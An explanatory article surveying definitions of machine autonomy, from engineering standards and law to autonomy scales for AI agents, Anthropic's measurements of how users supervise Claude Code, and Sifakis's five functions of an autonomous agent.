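# What makes an artificial system autonomous: planning toward goals, self-awareness and the creation of new goals

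## What does it mean to call a machine autonomous?

An autonomous machine directs some part of its own behaviour without a person steering it step by step. Engineers use the term for self-driving cars, drones, spacecraft and delivery robots, and for programs that have no body. They disagree about how much self-direction the term requires and which of a machine's activities must be self-directed.

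The word "autonomy" joins the Greek words for "self" and "law". Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, translates it as self-governance. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, narrows this for machines by taking governance to mean control, as in the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. A system can control itself without controlling everything that acts on it. Wheeler gives the example of a footballer who allows for the wind and scores from a free kick. The wind helped to move the ball, but the player still controlled the kick.

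*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two everyday senses of "autonomy", self-sufficiency (the ability to take care of oneself) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). A machine can have plenty of one and little of the other. For example, NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than their operators allowed. A sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them because failure would have been very expensive. The opposite error is to leave a machine to itself in conditions it cannot cope with.

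### Automation and autonomy

Most definitions of autonomy start by contrasting it with automation. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (Hager, Rus and colleagues, 2015) defines automation as carrying out a process by a fixed set of rules with little or no human interaction. The rules may be the same for every case, as in an aircraft autopilot, or differ from case to case, as on a production line that makes several products. In both kinds of system, people set the rules in advance, and engineers can usually test the system on all the inputs they expect or on a representative sample. The paper defines an autonomous system as one that achieves a given goal without outside input while following the laws and rules that constrain it. A self-driving car, for example, reaches an address while obeying traffic laws. According to the paper, the difference is that nobody can write explicit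 instructions for every goal and situation such a car may face.

Reacting to its surroundings is not enough to make a machine autonomous. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a robotics textbook, describes a welding robot that uses feedback to correct its motor commands. The textbook still classes it as classical automation, because engineers have arranged the factory so that the robot encounters few surprises. A US Defense Department planning document, quoted in the lecture slides *On Autonomy* (Omicini, 2013), draws nearly the same boundary. An automatic system can follow a path set by someone else and compensate for small disturbances, but it cannot work out the path from a goal.

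*Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), a paper on uncrewed aircraft, notes that autonomy has no standard definition. Some of the disagreement is about classification. Gammelli and colleagues treat autonomy as a special kind of automation, while Hager and colleagues treat the two as separate categories. Other differences matter more because they affect which systems count as autonomous. The aircraft paper describes autonomous systems as ones that learn and adapt, so a robot that planned its routes well but never learned anything would meet Hager and colleagues' definition but not fit this description.

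Researchers disagree about how autonomous a thermostat is. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, considers how the device makes decisions and calls it automated rather than autonomous, because it switches a heater on at one temperature and off at another, its goals never change, and its sensor readings need no interpretation. Bradshaw and colleagues judge it against its very limited task, and within that task they credit it with an admirable degree of self-sufficiency and self-directedness.

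A route-planning program does exactly as programmed, just as an automatic system does. But the programmers of an automatic system wrote its responses, while the programmers of the planner wrote a procedure that works out a response from a goal and a description of the situation, and they may not know beforehand what that response will be. The common distinction, repeated by Rakow, that an automatic system does exactly as programmed and an autonomous one can make choices is therefore too simple.

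### A delivery robot and the terms it needs

*Prototypical Applications*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023), describes a wheeled robot that carries parcels and drinks between rooms. It can push doors but not pull them, and a stairway on its floor is a hazard. The textbook mentions hospitals as another place where such a robot could work. Suppose one carries medicine from a hospital's loading dock to a ward. On an ordinary day it has to deal with closed doors, people who step in its way, and a low battery. One day a burst pipe floods the main corridor, which nobody planned for.

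The robot is an *agent*, a system that senses its environment and acts on it to pursue goals. When engineers say that an agent "knows" or "chooses", they mean that it stores information and selects actions, without implying that it experiences anything. The *environment* is whatever surrounds the agent and can affect it or be affected by it, which here includes corridors, doors, patients and staff. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, lists what an agent's behaviour at any moment depends on. For the hospital robot, the list would include the floor plan its designers loaded, what its sensors detect now, what happened on earlier trips, its goals, and its abilities, such as pushing doors.

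A *goal* is a condition that the agent's behaviour must bring about (reach the ward) or keep true (never hit anyone). Goals can conflict, and stopping whenever a person appears is not always safe. *Agent Design Space*, also from Poole and Mackworth, notes that a moving robot has momentum and cannot stop at once, and that people behind may run into it if it brakes suddenly. Designers therefore also have to supply preferences, such as how much delay to accept for a given gain in safety.

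A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation the agent may be in, or for each history of what it has sensed and done. Histories matter because corridors often look alike, so a robot may not be able to tell where it is from a single camera image, and knowing where it was a second earlier helps. A policy can be anything from ten lines of instructions to a very large neural network.

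*Planning* is choosing actions by working out where they would lead, given how the environment may respond. According to *Planning with Certainty*, another chapter of the textbook, an agent needs goals, a model of the environment and a model of its own actions to do this. The model of an action describes when the agent can carry it out and what results. For example, a robot must be on the correct side of a door to push it open, and afterwards the way through is clear.

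Suppose the main corridor takes a robot four minutes and the service corridor seven, but a fire door in the main corridor is sometimes shut. Driving to the shut door and back takes three minutes, and the robot must then use the service corridor, for a total of ten. If the door is shut with probability *p*, the main corridor takes on average 4(1 − *p*) + 10*p* minutes, or 4 + 6*p*, which is less than seven when *p* is below one half. A robot that makes this comparison is planning, while one that always takes the main corridor because an engineer once did the calculation is following a fixed rule, though on most days an observer couldn't tell them apart.

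The *environment model* is the agent's internal representation of its surroundings and how they change. If the robot can detect the water from the burst pipe and mark the corridor as blocked, its existing planner can find another route, and it hardly matters that the event is new. If its model can't represent water on a floor, the robot may plan correctly from that model and still drive into the water. *Agent Design Space* lists judging how slippery a floor is from its shininess as one of the things a robot would have to learn.

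### Independent of whom, in what, and where

Calling a robot autonomous can mean several things, depending partly on what the robot is independent of. *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) argues that autonomy is a relation, and treats independence from environmental stimuli separately from independence from other agents. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) makes the relation more specific by defining it for a particular goal and a resource needed to achieve it. A robot that delivers medicine in a hospital may need nobody to steer it and still depend on a porter to load the medicine and on the hospital for electricity.

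Whether a machine seems autonomous can depend on the observer. *Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy* (2016) gives the example of a highly automated weapon, which looks autonomous to the opponent, who cannot control it, but automatic to its operator, who can control it.

A second claim concerns what the machine decides for itself. The robot may choose only its actions, such as which corridor to take. It may also acquire its own knowledge, for example by discovering that the service corridor fills with trolleys at noon. Or it may also set its own goals, for example by making deliveries that no one requested. Castelfranchi separates executive autonomy, which concerns how to pursue a goal, from motivational autonomy, which concerns the goals themselves. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, the computer scientist Michael Luck and his colleagues reserve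 the term "autonomy" for the second kind, because they define autonomy as generating one's own goals.

These are easy to confuse. *What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) observes that an autonomous system may refuse a user's request because it conflicts with goals the developer built in. For example, a passenger cannot tell a self-driving car to ignore traffic laws. If a nurse orders the robot through the flooded corridor and it refuses, it may seem to have a will of its own. More likely, it is putting its engineers' instructions above the nurse's, so it is independent of the user because it depends on the developer.

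Molina grades autonomy partly by how little the user has to intervene and partly by the variety of situations in which the system still performs well enough. Makers of driverless vehicles specify this range of situations as an *operational design domain*, the places, weather and traffic in which they guarantee correct operation. Bradshaw and colleagues make the same point about the thermostat, which controls the temperature of a living room without supervision but was never designed to serve as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. No machine or person performs competently in every task and situation, so "fully autonomous" means little without a specified task and conditions.

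These claims do not combine into a single score. A robot that shuttles along a sealed tunnel for a year without human help needs less intervention than one that roams a whole hospital and calls a porter once a week, but the hospital robot copes with more situations. Which is more autonomous depends on how much weight one gives to each criterion. Bradshaw and colleagues object to scales of autonomy levels partly because it isn't always clear which of two cases belongs higher.

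### Four families of definition

The definitions in use fall into four broad families, and the flooded corridor separates them fairly well.

- Acting without human intervention. The machine carries out its task with nobody stepping in. A robot that took the detour because an engineer had written "if blocked, use the service corridor" would pass, and one that stopped and called a porter would not.
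- Reaching given goals under uncertainty. Gammelli and colleagues belong here, since they require decisions that draw on an evolving understanding of the environment and its relation to the robot's goals. The detour has to come from the robot's own estimate of where it is and what lies ahead.
- Creating new knowledge and goals. The robot would have to learn something from the flood, and on the stricter versions adopt an aim it did not have before, such as inspecting the corridor after heavy rain. Wheeler's demanding sense of the word lies at the far end of this family: a fully autonomous agent arrives at its own life-plan and revises it in the light of experience.
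- Maintaining oneself as organisms do. *A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents* takes living things as its model, and on this view an autonomous system produces and sustains itself, as a cell does. The delivery robot fails whatever it does about the water, because other people make its parts and replace them.

A system can meet a later one of these conditions without meeting all the earlier ones. A bacterium, for example, meets the last condition but does not plan a route to a ward.

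### What "independent of implementation" asks

At a junction, a delivery robot must turn left for the main corridor or right for the service corridor. One manufacturer's robot stores a map and runs a search program that compares the two routes and picks the quicker one. A rival's robot uses a neural network, whose numerical weights have been adjusted by training on thousands of recorded deliveries. The network takes in camera images and a destination and outputs "left" or "right", but nobody can identify a map inside it. If the two robots turn the same way in every situation, they have the same policy. Whether autonomy is independent of implementation depends on whether the difference in machinery could still make one robot autonomous and the other not.

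A *behavioural specification* states requirements only in terms of inputs and outputs, so it cannot distinguish the search program from the network. A *functional specification* names internal functions and the relations between them, but leaves open which technique or material implements them. For example, it might require that the system have an environment model and use it to choose a route. The search program clearly meets that requirement, but the network meets it only if something in its weights functions as a model.

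Gammelli and colleagues expect capable robots to have the functions however their makers build them. When one network runs from sensors to motors, the boundaries between perceiving, deciding and acting blur, but they maintain that the robot must still have each capability to some degree. Sifakis also ties autonomy to functionality rather than to specific techniques. This is a sensible guide for engineers, but it doesn't establish that a given network contains an environment model. Somebody would have to examine the network to find that out.

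In Rakow's formal account, a car forms beliefs about its situation, and its decision is autonomous only if the action is a rational choice given those beliefs. In one example, the car is unsure which of two positions it is starting from, and each position calls for a different action, so its beliefs don't single out either action. An engineer who knows the true position can still write a rule that makes the car do the right thing. Rakow classes that car as automatic, even though it succeeds, because its beliefs don't support the action it takes over the alternative.

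The distinction between automation and autonomy has the same problem. Hager and colleagues define automation by rules that somebody fixed in advance, so a robot that looked up the correct turn for every situation in a table would count as automated, however well it behaved. They point out that nobody can write such a table for situations nobody has anticipated, so the robot would eventually meet something like the burst pipe and fail. That is surely right for a hospital. In a small enough building, though, somebody could write the whole table, and nobody could then tell by watching a robot whether it was looking up its turns or working them out.

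## How do standards, laws and engineers define autonomy?

People who write standards and laws need definitions of autonomy that others can apply to real machines. They disagree about whether an autonomous machine must work out its own course of action and whether it must be able to change its own goals. The same robot can count as autonomous under one standard but not under another from the same organisation.

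### Definitions in standards and law

The Defense Science Board is a committee that advises the US Department of Defense on technology. Its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) classes a system as automated if it follows prescriptive rules that permit no deviation. An autonomous system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action to accomplish goals", using its knowledge and understanding of the world, itself and the situation. A hospital delivery robot that picks one of two routes an engineer stored only selects, while one that builds a route from a map of the corridors also composes. The robot needs knowledge of itself because, if it can't tell that its battery is low, it may choose a route it can't finish.

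The study also describes autonomy as the result of delegation, in which someone authorises a system to make a decision within set boundaries. An autonomous system therefore needs both the ability and the permission to make the decision, but it does not need to choose its own goals. The Board already counted route navigation as available, but listed "goal definition" among the technologies that might become available in the long term.

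The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) states more explicitly where goals come from. Its *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008) defines autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act to achieve goals "as assigned by its human operator(s)" or by another system. Even a system the framework calls "fully autonomous" carries out an assigned mission, within a defined scope and without human intervention, while adapting to conditions.

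Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) give conflicting definitions of autonomy. *Robotics — Vocabulary* (ISO 8373, 2021) defines it as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022), published jointly with the IEC, uses "autonomous" only for a system "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. It uses "automated" for a machine that works without human intervention under specified conditions. A robot that delivers medicine all day by itself is therefore autonomous under ISO 8373 but only automated under ISO/IEC 22989.

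The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a much lower threshold for autonomy. It defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which its preamble explains as some degree of independence from human involvement. ISO/IEC 22989 uses almost the same phrase about AI systems, but with "automation" in place of "autonomy". The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude systems designed to work solely with full manual human involvement. A system that needs a person to supply its inputs still meets the autonomy condition if it produces the output by itself.

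The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 defines "autonomous mobile machinery" as mobile machinery with a mode in which all its essential safety functions work throughout its area of operation without an operator's permanent involvement. In a glossary entry, bidt, a Bavarian institute that studies digital transformation, objects that under this definition a machine would cease to be autonomous as soon as one of those functions was no longer guaranteed, when it would be more intuitive to call the machine unsafe. The objection seems right, because a delivery robot that drives on alone after its obstacle sensor fails is dangerous but still driving itself.

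### Goals achieved under uncertainty

Control engineers design the mechanisms that keep machines such as aircraft and steel mills running as intended, and one of them, Antsaklis (2019), defines autonomy as a matter of degree. *Defining Autonomy and Measuring its Levels* calls a system autonomous with respect to a set of goals, *G*, and a set of uncertainties, *U*, if it can achieve every goal in *G* despite everything in *U*, with no outside help. For a car's cruise control, the goal is a roughly constant speed, and the uncertainties include slopes, gusts of wind and a cold engine. An airport train on rails faces few uncertainties beyond the flow of passengers at each station. A car in a city has to cope with pedestrians, other drivers and the weather, so a car that reached its destinations without help would be more autonomous than the train.

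Some comparisons of this kind require no measurement. Suppose two robots deliver medicine. The first can handle shut doors and people in its way, and the second can handle both of these and a flooded corridor. The second is more autonomous, because it achieves the same goal under all the uncertainties the first can handle and one more. A third robot can't handle a flood, but it collects used trays as well as delivering medicine. It achieves more goals than the second robot under fewer uncertainties, so their sets of goals and uncertainties alone don't settle which is more autonomous.

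Antsaklis ranks such cases by assigning a number to each set and multiplying:

*L* = *M*<sub>G</sub> × *M*<sub>U</sub>

Here *L* is the level of autonomy, *M*<sub>G</sub> measures the goals by their number, importance and complexity, and *M*<sub>U</sub> measures the uncertainties by their number, size and frequency. If the robot that copes with floods scores 2 for goals and 6 for uncertainties, and the tray collector scores 4 and 3, both have a level of 12. Someone who thought floods too rare to matter would lower the 6, and the tray collector would then have the higher level. The result therefore depends on a judgement about what matters, which the formula can't supply. Antsaklis suggests entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability, for the uncertainties, but has no equally definite measure for the goals.

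A second version of the formula divides the measure of the goals by a measure of the outside interventions the system needs. A simple thermostat needs residents to change its setting when they go out or go to bed. A smart thermostat that detects whether anybody is home needs fewer changes, so it has a higher level of autonomy. The two formulas agree only because Antsaklis assumes that the measure of interventions is the inverse of the measure of uncertainties. In practice, a robot might need few interventions because it can handle many uncertainties, or because it works in a corridor where little unexpected happens.

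Antsaklis deliberately defines autonomy without specifying how a system achieves its goals. By this definition, a robot that looked up every turn in a table would be autonomous in a building small enough for the table to cover. The Defense Science Board would class the same robot as automated.

### Three machines

A lift controller, a robotaxi and a coding agent show how much these definitions differ. An ordinary lift controller keeps the lift moving in one direction while there are calls ahead, then reverses it. The robotaxi carries passengers without a driver inside an area its operator has mapped, and remote staff can help when it gets stuck. The coding agent is a program built on a language model. A user describes a change to some software, and the agent reads and edits files and runs tests until it finishes or needs to ask something.

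| Definition | Lift controller | Robotaxi | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board | No, it follows fixed rules | Yes | Yes |
| NIST | Barely, since it hardly perceives or plans | Yes | Outside the framework's scope |
| ISO (robotics) | Yes, in a low degree | Yes, while it needs no human help | Outside the vocabulary's scope |
| ISO/IEC (AI) | No, it is automated | No, it is automated | No, unless intermediate goals count |
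| EU AI Act (autonomy condition only) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Antsaklis | Yes, for few goals and uncertainties | Yes, within its area | Yes, for tasks it finishes alone |

Definitions of autonomy disagree about an ordinary lift because it runs all day without human help but never works out anything new. Passengers press buttons, but this assigns the lift a task, like giving a robotaxi an address, and isn't intervention. A definition based on the absence of intervention therefore has to count the lift as autonomous, at least at the bottom of a scale. A controller that searched for the best way to group passengers would also come closer to the Defense Science Board's definition. The ordinary lift meets the AI Act's autonomy condition but would not be an AI system under the Act, because the preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people.

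The coding agent has no body, so two of the definitions don't cover it. NIST wrote its framework for machines in physical environments. But the Defense Science Board includes software, which it calls "autonomy at rest", as opposed to the "autonomy in motion" of vehicles and robots. The agent composes a course of action when it decides which files to read and which tests to run. It is harder to say whether it also has the self-knowledge the Board requires, because the Board does not specify how much a system must know about itself.

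### Why one ISO definition excludes almost everything

A robotaxi changes its route many times a day, but not its passenger's destination or the area the company has mapped. For a system to be autonomous, ISO/IEC 22989 requires a change in something like the destination or the area. The bidt glossary notes that this requirement contradicts several other definitions, which state explicitly that the goal is predetermined. One of them, from acatech, the German academy of engineering, calls a system autonomous only if it achieves a predetermined goal independently and in a way that suits the situation, without human control or detailed programming.

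The clause about oversight excludes even more systems. Read literally, it would exclude a robotaxi that picked its own destinations if somebody in a control room watched it and could stop it, because the car would be changing its goal under external oversight. ISO/IEC calls a system "heteronomous" if it operates under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight. Most machines in use have somebody who can intervene, so nearly all of them would be heteronomous, however cleverly they behaved.

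Other entries in the same standard suggest that this strictness is deliberate. The standard defines an AI system as one that generates outputs for "human-defined objectives", and an AI agent as an "automated entity" that acts to achieve its goals. These entries don't contradict each other, because a system could start from a human-defined objective and then alter it. But the standard evidently treats ordinary AI agents as automated.

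Whether a system meets the definition depends largely on what counts as a goal. A coding agent told to make a web page load faster may first aim to find the slow part of the program and then to rewrite it. If these intermediate aims are goals, the agent modifies its goals all the time, and so does a delivery robot that heads for the lift before the ward. The definition would then cover almost anything that plans, leaving aside the problem of oversight. The phrase "intended domain of use or goal" suggests the narrower reading, in which the goal is the purpose that people gave the system.

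On that reading, ISO/IEC 22989 stays close to the literal meaning of autonomy, which is giving oneself one's own law. But the word then describes nothing that most customers would want to buy. For example, if a robotaxi extended its own domain of use by driving outside its mapped area, its operator would call that a fault.

### Scales of autonomy

Many engineers grade autonomy in levels instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. BSI (2024), the British standards body, defines autonomy in its vocabulary for new kinds of aviation as a characteristic represented by a scale of human oversight and control. It uses a separate term, "autonomous operation", for cases where the human is out of the loop altogether. Such scales come from research on human operators, and the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading the risks of AI agents inside companies, traces them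 to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles.

The best-known scale today is for cars. It comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, published by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 the car controls either its steering or its speed, and at Level 2 it controls both while the person watches the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system also handles its own failures, for example by pulling over, but only within its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for. A Level 5 system has no such limit.

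People often call these "levels of autonomy", but J3016 recommends against using the word "autonomous" for driving automation. One reason is that a car may depend on communication with outside systems for important functions, in which case "cooperative" would describe it better. Another is that even the most advanced system obeys its users' commands and so doesn't govern itself. The standard's definition of the driving task also excludes deciding where to go. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is technically equivalent to J3016, so ISO has published this recommendation as well as two conflicting definitions of autonomy.

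The SAE International standard uses level numbers as labels for what the manufacturer designed a feature to do. The levels are unranked categories, and the standard rules out fractions such as 2.5. One car can have a Level 2 feature for motorways and a Level 4 feature that parks it.

Antsaklis nevertheless tries to put numbers on the six levels, but the results depend heavily on the choice of measure. One calculation keeps the goals at 10 and raises the uncertainties from 0.1 to 10, which gives levels of autonomy of 1, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Another in the same paper uses interventions, which fall from 10 through 8, 6, 4 and 2 to 0.1, and gives 1, 1.25, 1.67, 2.5, 5 and 100. A Level 4 car is four-fifths as autonomous as a Level 5 car by the first method and one-twentieth as autonomous by the second. Both methods put the levels in the same order, but the numbers don't support any conclusion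 beyond that order.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role. An *operator* directs every action. A *collaborator* plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point. A *consultant* gives expertise and preferences when the agent, which leads the work, asks for them. An *approver* is involved only when the agent fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission. An *observer* can only read the logs and press an emergency off switch. The coding agent Devin is an example of an agent with an approver, and The AI Scientist, which carries out research projects, is an example of one with an observer.

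The roles are easier to apply than a general notion of independence because a designer can check which controls the user has. They also reveal practical problems at each level. For instance, if an agent constantly requests approval, the user may stop paying attention and approve everything.

However, level numbers mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, also describes an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, in which Level 2 is AI as a consultant that the person consults. At Level 3 of the newer scale, the AI consults the person.

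### One scale or several

In their 2013 article on the myths of autonomous systems, Bradshaw and colleagues include the belief that autonomy has only one dimension. A single number can't show whether a machine is self-sufficient, self-directed or both. They also reject the idea that levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for planning how to develop such systems.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, had reached a similar conclusion the year before. Its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many department-funded studies of autonomy levels and judged them counter-productive for design because they drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. The studies also wrongly implied that a vehicle would stay at one level for a whole mission. An aircraft might take off and land by itself but still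 need a person to interpret its camera images. The Board recommended that designers instead decide, for each phase of a mission, which cognitive functions to give the computer and which to leave to the human.

A profile answers part of the objection by scoring several dimensions separately, so nobody has to decide which system is more autonomous overall. NIST had already proposed one with axes for mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from humans. A robot in a sealed tunnel scores high on independence and low on environmental complexity, while one that roams a hospital has the reverse scores.

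Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose profiling AI agents on four dimensions, which Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists as autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is the power to affect the environment, and generality is the range of tasks an agent can perform. A lift controller could score high on autonomy, because it needs hardly any supervision, but close to zero on goal complexity and generality. This profile is more informative than a low overall score, and it explains why people hesitate to call the lift autonomous even though nobody operates it.

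*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes a related distinction for use in regulated industries. Its levels of autonomy describe who controls and reviews the work, and its levels of agency describe how far the agent's actions can reach. A hospital would reduce its robot's autonomy by requiring a porter to approve every trip, and its agency by taking away its key to the medicine store. Approval doesn't make an action reversible, so a manager who wants to limit the damage from mistakes may do better to take away the key.

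A buyer who compares profiles to choose one robot still has to weigh the dimensions against each other. Each dimension can also hide differences between robots, since "independence from humans" covers both how often a robot needs help and how much help it needs. Using a single profile for a whole mission would repeat the mistake the Defense Science Board criticised in 2012, so a robot whose role changes between the corridor and the ward would need two profiles.

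### What a system can do and what people let it do

A robot's capacity to choose its own route is separate from its permission to do so. One hospital may make a delivery robot wait for a porter's permission even when the robot can find its way around a flood. Another may let a robot choose its own detours even though the robot often chooses badly.

Definitions of autonomy use different criteria. Antsaklis defines it by what a system can achieve. Feng and colleagues treat it as a design decision about the user's involvement, separate from capability, so a highly capable model can run at a low level of autonomy. J3016 classifies a driving feature by what its designers intended, so a Level 4 feature on a test car remains Level 4 even though a test driver supervises it and takes over when necessary.

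Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, tried to measure how much autonomy people give to agents in practice. Its researchers used two sources from late 2025 and early 2026. One was Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where they could follow a session from start to finish. The other was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. These calls covered many more uses than Claude Code, but the researchers could examine each call only in isolation.

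Anthropic timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because this rise was smooth and did not jump when new models came out, Anthropic infers that the models were not the only cause, and that users were also trusting the agent more and giving it more ambitious work.

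Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy they exercise. Part of its evidence comes from its own staff, whose average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop is consistent with people having supervised the agent more than they needed to, but the product was also improving, so they may have needed to intervene less.

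The study also compares its timings with an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent model, had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. As Anthropic acknowledges, this measures how difficult a task is, while the 45 minutes measures how long an agent ran. Someone who needs a task done correctly nineteen times out of twenty also has good reason to keep watching an agent that fails half the time. An overhang probably existed, but its size can't be determined from these figures.

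People supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They therefore granted the agent more autonomy if it is measured by approvals, but less if it is measured by interruptions. Anthropic attributes the change to users watching for trouble instead of checking each step in advance. Part of it may also come from the default settings, which require approval until the user turns it off.

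Among customers' agents, 73 per cent of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. People were involved in 87 per cent of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Claude made these classifications and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. But customers may also have reviewed the results later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

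The study concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy a deployment has in practice. The same model can have a lot of autonomy in one company and very little in another. This fits the Defense Science Board's idea of delegation better than it fits a definition based on capacity alone. It also means that testing a model before release can't establish how autonomous it will be.

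An agent can also limit its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Some of those questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed. Every question reduces autonomy if autonomy means the absence of human involvement. But the Defense Science Board requires an autonomous system to choose a course of action from what it knows about itself and the situation, and an agent does this when it notices that it lacks information and asks for help. The delivery robot that stops at the edge of the water and calls a porter may be doing the same.

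## Which functions does an autonomous agent combine?

To stop at the edge of a flood and call a porter, a delivery robot has to pick out the water in its camera images, work out that the water blocks its route, and put safety ahead of speed. Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, has been trying since 2018 to list the functions that an autonomous agent needs. Most of the functions have stayed on his list through every revision, but one has changed in both name and purpose.

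### The five functions

In 2018, Sifakis defined autonomy as an agent's capacity to achieve a set of coordinated goals by its own means, without human intervention, while adapting to changes in its environment. He divided this capacity into five functions. Four form a chain from the sensors to the motors, and the fifth supervises it.

*Perception* turns raw sensor signals, such as camera images or laser readings, into information about the type, state and sometimes identity of each nearby object or agent. In a hospital, a patch of moving pixels might become "bed, three metres ahead, coming this way".

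*Reflection* uses this information to build and update the environment model. Despite its name, it mostly concerns the outside world. The model has to cover where things are and how they behave, so reflection also draws on stored knowledge, such as how fast porters usually push beds. When the surroundings change in kind, for example when a corridor floods, the change has to match a pattern the agent already has.

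*Goal management* chooses which of the agent's available goals to pursue now, given the state of the model. Some goals are critical, such as never hitting anyone, and others are best-effort, such as saving battery power. The goal manager prioritizes critical goals, looks for the largest set of goals that don't conflict, and passes them to the planner.

*Planning* takes the chosen goals and the environment model and works out commands for the motors.

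*Self-adaptation* adjusts the agent's behaviour through learning and reasoning. It checks whether the information passing between the other modules is consistent, looks for significant changes in the environment, and sends instructions to the goal manager. An instruction may change a number that affects the choice of goals, such as the expected wait for a lift, or it may add or remove a goal because something exceptional has happened or another agent has asked. After the pipe bursts, for example, self-adaptation could give the robot the goal of warning other robots.

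The functions share a *knowledge repository*. Engineers fill part of it in advance with maps, object types, goals and methods for solving problems. The agent adds the rest while it works, including estimates it has learned and failures it has detected. A hospital robot might start with a floor plan and later record that the service corridor is slow at noon.

Machines and people can share the five functions. On a production line, controllers may run the equipment while staff supervise and coordinate the whole. Sifakis therefore describes a system's level of autonomy by how much of each function is done by a machine and how much by people. A system is fully autonomous when a machine performs all five. This profile resembles the one NIST proposed, except that its dimensions are parts of the agent's work.

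### From a thermostat to a self-driving car

Sifakis introduces the functions by comparing five machines. He states what the thermostat, chess robot and car need, but the entries below for the shuttle and soccer robot are inferences from his descriptions.

| Machine | What it takes in | How it decides | Functions it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Room temperature and the state of the heater | Follows a complete rule written in advance | None |
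| Automatic train shuttle | Position and speed of the cars, state of the equipment | Follows a ready-made rule for safety, and computes other commands during the journey | Planning and some self-adaptation |
| Chess robot | Still images of the board | Computes moves during the game | Goal management and planning |
| Soccer robot | Moving images of the players and ball | Computes plans during the game, against the clock | All five, though reflection has an easier job |
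| Self-driving car | Data from several kinds of sensor about nearby vehicles, obstacles and signals | Computes plans while driving | All five |

The thermostat ranks lowest because its task requires none of the functions. Its goal is fixed, its rule is supplied in advance, and it can observe and control everything in its environment that is relevant to its task.

In practice, nobody could write a complete rule for playing chess. The chess robot instead chooses a strategy for the current position and computes moves that serve it. But it can see the whole board and the rules never change, so it needs little perception or reflection. The soccer robot has to plan while the players are moving, and it has to balance attack and defence to win within 90 minutes. Because the pitch and the rules stay the same, it uses reflection mainly to track positions and speeds. The car's task is harder still because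 the number of vehicles and obstacles around it keeps changing and traffic rules are difficult to formalise. Cars' goals may also conflict, and the cars have to resolve the conflict while moving.

The shuttle is hard to classify. Like the thermostat, it takes numerical inputs that need no interpretation, has fixed goals and follows a safety rule that engineers wrote in advance. It differs only in computing commands during the journey, to suit the passenger load and keep the ride comfortable. If engineers replaced those commands with a fixed timetable, this difference would disappear.

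### What changed between 2018 and 2026

Perception, reflection, goal management and planning kept the same names and roles for years, but the name and description of the fifth function changed. In keynote slides from July 2019, Sifakis calls it "self-awareness/adaptation" and describes it as the ability to create new knowledge about the situation and new goals. Douglas (2019), in *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems*, reports almost the same name from a lecture that September. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, go back to "self-adaptation". Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, call it "knowledge management" and say it updates the repository, including adding new concepts and goals. Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, describes it as producing and applying knowledge to make up for uncertainty.

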